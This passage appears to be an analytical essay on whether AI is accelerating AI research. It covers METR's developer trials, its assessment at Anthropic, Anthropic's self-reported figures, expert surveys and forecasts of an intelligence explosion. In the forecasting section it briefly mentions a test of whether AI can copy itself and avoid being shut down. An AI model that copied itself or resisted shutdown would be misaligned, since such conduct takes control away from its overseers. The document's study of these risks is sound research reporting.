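### Naam's claim that the loop is too weak

In a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the technology writer Ramez Naam claims that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. But he doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

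He argues partly that AI does much worse at real research than at benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's figures on how often its models complete research tasks without help. In those figures, the models are reliable only on short tasks. An AI that improved itself without people would have to carry out many tasks in a row, including some that take a person weeks or months.

Cunningham and colleagues' model offers a rough check on the size of the gap. In that model, if the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, AI would have made research only about 28 to 64 per cent more productive since early 2025. Anthropic's staff claim far larger gains. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Naam's range of 5 to 10 times is therefore too pessimistic to fit the Anthropic figure, but it is not extreme.

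The gap could also shrink quickly. If the loop became twice as strong each year, a fivefold gap would close in a little over two years and a tenfold gap in a little over three. Nobody has measured how fast the loop is getting stronger, so even if we knew the exact size of the gap today, we could not predict when, or whether, it will close.

His evidence about unaided work is also less decisive than it seems. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. The important figure is therefore the rate of that decline, and an AI system that often needs help may still be reducing people's share.

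Smith, who calls himself agnostic, says that Naam's case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions" and that we will have to wait and see. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says he could be the next. He agrees with the economists that better data are needed.

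## Measurements of AI doing AI research

The growth models need a figure for how much AI speeds up research, and most figures so far have been guesses by people who use AI. A controlled trial can produce a better estimate by timing people on the same kind of work with and without AI, with the condition chosen at random.

### Trials with software developers

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial of AI tools in early 2025, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI tools were allowed.

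The programmers took about 19 per cent longer with AI than without it, but they did not notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The slowdown is now out of date, because it reflects the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between perceived and measured speed may have lasted longer, since it depends on how well people judge their own work. Surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them need to allow for errors of that size.

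METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might be randomly assigned to work without AI, and others withheld tasks they did not want to do without it.

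If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves a quarter of the time. But if the programmer withholds every task on which AI helps from the trial, the trial will show no saving. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, which makes this kind of trial harder to run.

Both trials also measured programming on existing projects, which is only part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research itself in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

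Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. The authors know their questions better than any other judge could, but they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Still, the outcome fits the view that AI can carry out experiments but can't yet produce research that experts accept. It does not show how much faster those experts would work with the same agents helping them, and AI companies mostly use agents to help researchers.

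### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about people and AI working together comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews. METR's staff also saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and headcount, and the company's spending on AI agents.

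METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's members disagreed, and the team said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

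The interval allows for statistical error within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR says may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the index did understate that progress, part of the measured acceleration isn't real. For example, using invented numbers, a rise from 10 points a year to 19 is a 1.9-fold acceleration, but if the true earlier rate was 13 points, the acceleration is less than 1.5-fold.

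The analyst also has to decide when the acceleration began. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the increase in the index's slope as 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on the date chosen for the break.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7, and METR later got 1.9 when it included the newest models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Distinguishing a single jump from a faster rate of progress requires later models, which outsiders cannot test in this case.

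#### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers work faster.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision as a trade-off and said many of METR's conclusions match his own.

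How fast Anthropic's models are improving is an empirical question, but readers outside the company can't examine most of the observations, so they have to judge how trustworthy observers such as METR are. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

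Even a reader who trusts METR completely doesn't know how someone else would interpret the missing evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic has published several figures of its own, and METR learned of others from Anthropic's staff. The figures range from 1.5 to 12, mostly because they measure different things. Two come from system cards, the documents developers publish with new models.

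| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of AI progress | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Speed-up of AI progress | 1.7 times |
| Company data for April to June 2026 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Staff polls in October 2026 | Each person's own productivity with AI | About 12 times |
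| Automation index for August 2026 | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent |

The largest figure, which is also the least reliable, comes from informal staff polls on Slack. It is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because making each person faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

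The staff's twelvefold gain and METR's twofold acceleration could both be correct, because AI may speed up only part of a project. If a ten-week project consists of five weeks of staff work and five weeks of training runs that can't be sped up, making the staff twelve times faster cuts their work to about three days. The project still takes almost five and a half weeks, so the company finishes it 1.85 times as fast.

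People made the same objection to an earlier claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the claim could mean that the company would be equally happy if it lost its AI but each employee did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It calls a gain of that kind very unlikely. A commenter on the forum version adds that bottlenecks would make the company's gain smaller than its employees'.

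The figure for code is a count rather than an opinion, but its implications for research still have to be inferred. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. A simple version of such a calculation assumes that research depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does. If code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If code counts for a third instead of half, output doubles.

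Kwa assumes that each line of code is worth as much as a line was before 2025. If agents write longer programs than people do, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the gain is smaller than this assumption implies. He notes that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

Anthropic's automation index measures the share of research that Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. A company could double its speed with people leading every project and AI assisting them, or hand over a quarter of its projects to AI and gain very little speed. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

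#### Risk reports and thresholds

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence before. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

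METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it. This matches METR's own findings in October that progress had roughly doubled, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration would be met if AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not think its models had reached that threshold.

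In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

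The threshold makes a vague worry measurable, as Turing's teleprinter test did for thinking. People can still dispute whether it has been reached, because the best estimate on the index is 1.9 and the interval extends well above and below 2. It is also unclear how to count acceleration that did not come from AI.

### From checkable tasks to general ability

All the estimates of the speed of progress depend on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. AI research includes such tasks, like making code run faster, but it also includes work that a program can't easily grade, like choosing the right problem for a team to work on for the next six months. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend beyond well-specified tasks to "messy" ones.

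One reason to expect this difference is that developers can train a model repeatedly on tasks that a computer grades, but they have no comparable supply of right answers about which research direction is best. An index of computer-graded tasks would then rise faster than the ability to do research.

The index could also underestimate the acceleration, because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their maximum, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks as one reason the acceleration may be overestimated. It also lists reasons the acceleration may be underestimated, including signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

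Ramez Naam thinks that the error is large and that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart or in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

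This is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because it has released less detailed data than OpenAI. He also measures what AI can do reliably by itself, whereas METR's interviewees said AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant. An assistant that fails one time in three can still save its user a lot of time if the user can quickly spot the failures.

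Another approach is to count discoveries rather than rely on test scores. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Outsiders can check records like these, and a discovery does not have to fit a test written beforehand.

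But such counts can mislead. The number of reported security flaws may rise because more people are looking for them or reporting them. A hundred minor theorems may matter less than one major one, a problem that also affected Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics. A laboratory's best ideas for training AI rarely appear in public records.

The benchmarks are becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to the second half of the title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

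Part of this gap is conceptual, because "twice as fast" depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. If capability used to triple every year on the exponential scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling the number of index points gained each year means capability rises ninefold a year. Neither description is more correct until we decide what a point on the index is worth. Measuring how much more research each new model helps people do would be a better way to tell whether the loop is getting stronger.

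### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A randomised trial measures the effect of AI by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it. METR had no comparable company that went without Claude from October 2025, so it had to compare Anthropic with its own past, when many other things were also different.

Growth in computing power was the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. But Anthropic's use of computing power had also been growing in the earlier period, and steady growth should produce a steady slope on the index. Computing power could explain a steeper slope only if it had grown faster than before. METR saw computing figures for many parts of training and is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

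That conclusion does not cover the chips a laboratory needs for experiments and for running its AI agents. Using those agents is part of how AI contributes to the research.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also explain the change, and METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez says that any of these three could have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for so long. That is reasonable for a burst of hiring, whose effect on the rate of progress should level off once the new people have settled in. It is less convincing for a breakthrough, because one good idea can take years to exploit.

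Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may be such an idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data that was not used to fit it. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People could have invented and developed such models without help from AI.

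METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives speedups from AI of about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

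The interviews and surveys fit a doubling caused by AI, according to METR, but they would also fit other explanations. Staff who believe that AI has made them several times faster would say so even if a new training method had caused most of the doubling. The 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning some teams its newest model and others an older one. The teams would share ideas and code, so the trial would probably understate the difference between the models, and the company might not want to slow any of its researchers down. But staff would find an older model easier to accept than working without AI, which METR's programmers refused to do.

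### From a doubled rate to self-sustaining acceleration

Even if METR is right that AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, whether that speed-up becomes a self-sustaining acceleration depends on how the next improvement affects the pace.

After the first step, a company whose gains will continue can look identical to one whose gains will shrink, as with the constant and halving chains of machines. Anthropic's record covers about a year since the break, and much of it comes from three models whose details are not public.

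Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) considers what METR's findings imply for each stage of the loop. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks that better models supply much more labour than he used to believe. He changed his mind less about how much that labour adds to total research effort.

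The doubtful part is the computing power for experiments. If researchers could do nothing useful without more of it, extra AI labour would not have helped. Davidson therefore thinks that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though only if AI labour caused it. A shortage of computing power could still slow the company later. In the standard formula from the growth models, an elasticity of 0.5 means that extra researchers can at most double output, however many are added. A company that AI had made 1.7 times faster might be close to such a limit or might have no limit.

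Davidson adds that if AI did not cause most of the acceleration, something else did, such as new training methods that gave more progress for the same effort. That would be evidence that research effort produces better models more easily than he had thought, which would also strengthen the loop. So anyone who accepts that progress has sped up should raise their estimate for at least one of the stages.

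METR looked for significant limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, and found no evidence of any. It is not confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the details of its analysis of bottlenecks, which economists would most like to compare with their models.

Self-sustaining acceleration would also have to continue without more chips or people, and Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. If research sped up while computing power grew at a steady rate, AI may deserve the credit, but the speedup would not show how fast research would go if computing power stopped growing. To find out, we would need a laboratory whose models kept improving while its chips and staff stayed the same, or a reliable estimate of what such a laboratory would achieve.

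The results therefore support recursive self-improvement in Ord's wide sense, in which AI helps to build better AI while people still do part of the work. They also make it more plausible that AI will one day do most of the research. They provide little evidence about Good's explosion or about machines far above the human level. The conditional claim remains untested because its condition has not yet been met. In October 2026, people still led most of Anthropic's research, and METR found only early signs that AI would soon make important contributions without them.

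## Surveys of experts and what changes their minds

Nobody can yet test what would follow if AI did most AI research, but many researchers and forecasters already have opinions about it. Surveying them can show whether they change their minds when new data come in, as they should if the question is empirical, but it can't establish whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

### The AI Impacts surveys

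AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent of those it reached.

About 300 of these respondents, chosen at random, were asked how likely they found an argument about an intelligence explosion "to be broadly correct". The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Within five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

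The question is therefore about the conditional claim, though it covers how fast all technology advances, not only AI. Other questions were about what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table below gives the year by which respondents thought this had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and their median answers about an intelligence explosion.

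| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of that point | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
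| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of it | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer, but opinions about the explosion hardly changed. Opinion was also divided. In every edition, more than half of the respondents gave the argument at least an "about even chance" of being correct, but that was also the median answer, so at least half gave it an even chance or less.

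The stability could be reasonable. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the second and third surveys, were good evidence that machines would match people sooner than most researchers had expected, but much weaker evidence about how fast progress would be afterwards. Someone who thought carefully about both questions could have moved their forecast date earlier and left their odds on the conditional claim at about even. The published estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, so they would not have changed those odds much either.

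But a respondent who had never thought about the argument might also choose the middle answer to mean "I don't know", and would have no reason to answer differently a year later. The scale could also hide some change, because an answer that rose from 42 to 58 per cent would stay in the same band. That can't be the whole explanation, since the answers given in exact percentages didn't change either, although people tend to round such guesses to numbers like 20 and 80. AI Impacts also surveyed a new group each time, so some people may have become more convinced while others became less so.

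The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts more than a year of progress in AI does. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date with a 50 per cent chance was 2116, about 70 years later than for all tasks, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave a probability for a given year implied 34. Any single date is therefore a poor forecast. The change in dates from 2022 to 2023 is more trustworthy because AI Impacts asked the same questions in the same ways both times.

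AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly lasting loss of human power, rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The results Portfolio reports are about timing and risk, so they don't show whether opinions about the explosion argument also changed.

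The analysis covered 1,580 people, and the response rate was only 10 per cent. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they predate most of the evidence from Anthropic about how much AI speeds up research. Portfolio adds that the survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

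A smaller and more recent poll shows that researchers also disagree about the present. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Recursive self-improvement already exists according to 26.2 per cent, while 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 per cent said it would never happen. Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with "reduced" human involvement. How much reduction is enough is a matter of definition, so some of these researchers may have agreed about what AI systems do today and still given different answers.

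### Interviews with 25 researchers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 people why they held their views and what would change them, which surveys with fixed answers don't show. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the people worked at leading AI companies, four others had done so before, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

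Field and colleagues described an intelligence explosion to the 25 researchers as AI developing better AI, ever faster, until the process no longer needs people. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, and nearly all were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research. However, in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Like Floridi, many accepted that an explosion could happen but were not convinced that it would.

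The paper's most prominent finding is that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of them were worried because faster AI research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, so the figure is not a count of people who expect an explosion.

The technical doubts were mostly about computing power, data and research ideas. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce plenty of both. A PhD student pointed out that even experts can't predict which idea will change the field, so it is hard to see what a model could learn this from.

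#### Laboratories and universities

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several thought automating AI research would take a conceptual breakthrough.

The company researchers attributed the difference to what they had seen. One said that colleagues remembered the objections from two and four years earlier, and that these "just turned out to be false". On this account, academics are more sceptical because they have less evidence.

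Others attributed the disagreement to differences in the people and incentives at companies and universities. Believers leave universities to join the companies, which have investors to impress. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and peer review rewards criticism. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". On this account, the two groups would still disagree even if they had the same evidence.

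The interviews can't separate these explanations, because the people with the most evidence also have the strongest incentives. One test would be to give outsiders the same access and see whether they changed their minds. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this a year later, although METR's staff were not typical academics.

Field and colleagues chose their participants for variety, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. Ten of them came through personal networks, including an AI safety training programme's. The proportions therefore can't be applied to AI researchers in general, but the reasons participants gave are informative however many people gave them.

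#### Evidence that would change their minds

In 22 of the interviews, people named milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. Some of the answers were specific enough to check:

- A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct.
- A company researcher was watching for AI that could complete software tasks that take a person 40 hours.
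- A researcher at a nonprofit suggested an AI system that trains a small language model almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably.
- The PhD student who doubted AI's ideas wanted AI to propose a new training method that works on a model with 30 billion parameters.
- A researcher at a large technology company wanted models to get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on.

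People who treated the question as a matter of faith or pure definition would have had trouble producing such a list. The interviewees also wanted different evidence from one another. The first two milestones are about programming, where AI has improved very quickly since the interviews. The last two are about having and judging ideas, where the sceptics expected AI to struggle. If Field and colleagues interviewed the same people again, they could find out who had changed their minds as promised and who had chosen a new milestone once AI reached the old one.

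### Forecasters who tried to resolve their disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an eight-week collaboration in April and May 2023 on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. An intelligence explosion is only one of the things that bear on that question.

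The institute formed two groups of 11 people. The "concerned" group consisted of specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The "sceptical" group had two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and by the end could summarise each other's arguments well.

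The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the arguments were not why they had changed their forecasts.

The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their forecasts by 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent.

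The 5 per cent figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely they are. A dramatic discovery might change a sceptic's mind completely, but it would add little to the average if the sceptic thought it very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would largely settle the matter, because if one existed, they would probably already disagree less. So the figure doesn't mean that all the evidence of the 2020s together would change so little.

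#### Where the two groups disagreed

Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after machines reach roughly the human level, which the amplification premise in Chalmers's argument also concerns. Someone could accept a fast explosion and still expect no catastrophe, for instance because the machines would follow instructions.

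The groups also weighed evidence differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. This is the same problem of choosing a reference class that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

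A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs to explain why the future will be different, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. Another commenter agreed but still saw a problem, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to convince people selected for their good predictions. That is a reason to be less confident in the argument, but how much less depends on whether people with a good record of predicting events such as elections and wars are also good at predicting an event with no precedent.

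Experts in other fields also fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on subjects other than AI. About 34 per cent said someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some had also been able to run studies together and learn when each side's theory held, whereas the AI forecasters could only argue about results that were still years away.

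#### METR's pilot study

Forecasters agreed more on a narrower question. METR (2025) worked with the same institute to ask eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The threefold acceleration would mean that effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

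The participants then gave new forecasts on the supposition that AI had reached certain milestones.

| Supposition | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects cut the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. A test on day-long research tasks would have made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to pass it by 2027.

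A forecaster who would raise an estimate after one result must lower it after the opposite result. Suppose a superforecaster gives the acceleration an 8 per cent chance, but would say 18 per cent if AI succeeded at the month-long projects. If success has a one in four chance, the forecast after a failure should be just under 5 per cent, so that the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 8 per cent.

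The specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely when METR asked about effects on society, such as a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. The specialists' median estimates were above 18 per cent for each such event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose a tenfold acceleration in progress. The specialists generally assumed that such fast progress would mean human-level AI, which would then transform the economy. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean human-level AI, and they expected physical obstacles and human decisions to prevent the economic transformation.

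There were only 18 participants, so these medians could easily have been different, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently from others. All of them were predicting how they would react to a result, and people may be as bad at that as they are at predicting how long an essay will take them.

### The statement of September 2026

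On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper about what would happen if automating AI research led to an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper came from a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge.

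They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. This definition is easier to meet than Good's description, because it doesn't require machines to end up far above the human level. A laboratory that made three years of progress in three months and then slowed down would meet it.

They are cautious about whether and when an intelligence explosion might happen. According to Stan, "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), which follows a report in The Guardian, they describe the evidence that software alone could drive an explosion as preliminary. They also list what could prevent one, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and the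 time that training runs take.

Some of this caution is lost when the paper is reported. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) first writes that, according to the paper, AI that automates its own improvement "will create" an explosion, but later writes that its authors consider one "far from certain". The first statement turns a possibility into a prediction, much as Good's "unquestionably" did.

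The statement is weaker evidence of what experts believe than a survey would be, because its signatories chose to sign and nobody knows how many others would have refused. Pachocki and Clark have seen data from inside their companies, so their opinions are better informed, but those companies also benefit when people believe their products are about to become extremely powerful. The signatories want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated AI research, and to prepare ways of slowing it down. They argue that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", which is a reason to prepare even if the probability of an explosion isn't high.

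### Reactions to METR's assessment

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. People who had made forecasts could now compare them with a measurement.

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best guess implies a factor of about 1.7, but the low end of its range implies only about 1.2, so the finding counts against his forecast but doesn't refute it.

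Mowshowitz says the report moved many people towards earlier dates but changed his own view only slightly. He had already revised it a lot because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and he believed them. He thinks people who made a large revision after the report were right to do so but had been wrong before. His view therefore also responded to evidence, most of which he had accepted earlier. Someone who trusted the companies less had good reason to wait for METR's report and more to learn from it.

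The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went much further, predicting that the world was "a couple of months away" from AI as good as the best humans at AI research, which would lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites this as an example of the expectations that METR's report has encouraged, but does not share them.

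Eryk Salvaggio's main reason is that the estimate rests on computer-graded tasks like those developers use to train models, which METR also gives as a reason for caution. This training makes a model more likely to write the kind of text that led it to correct answers. He accepts that this has made models better at code and mathematics, but says it doesn't follow that they have improved at the other skills they would need in order to improve themselves. He and METR therefore disagree more about what to expect next than about the measurement.

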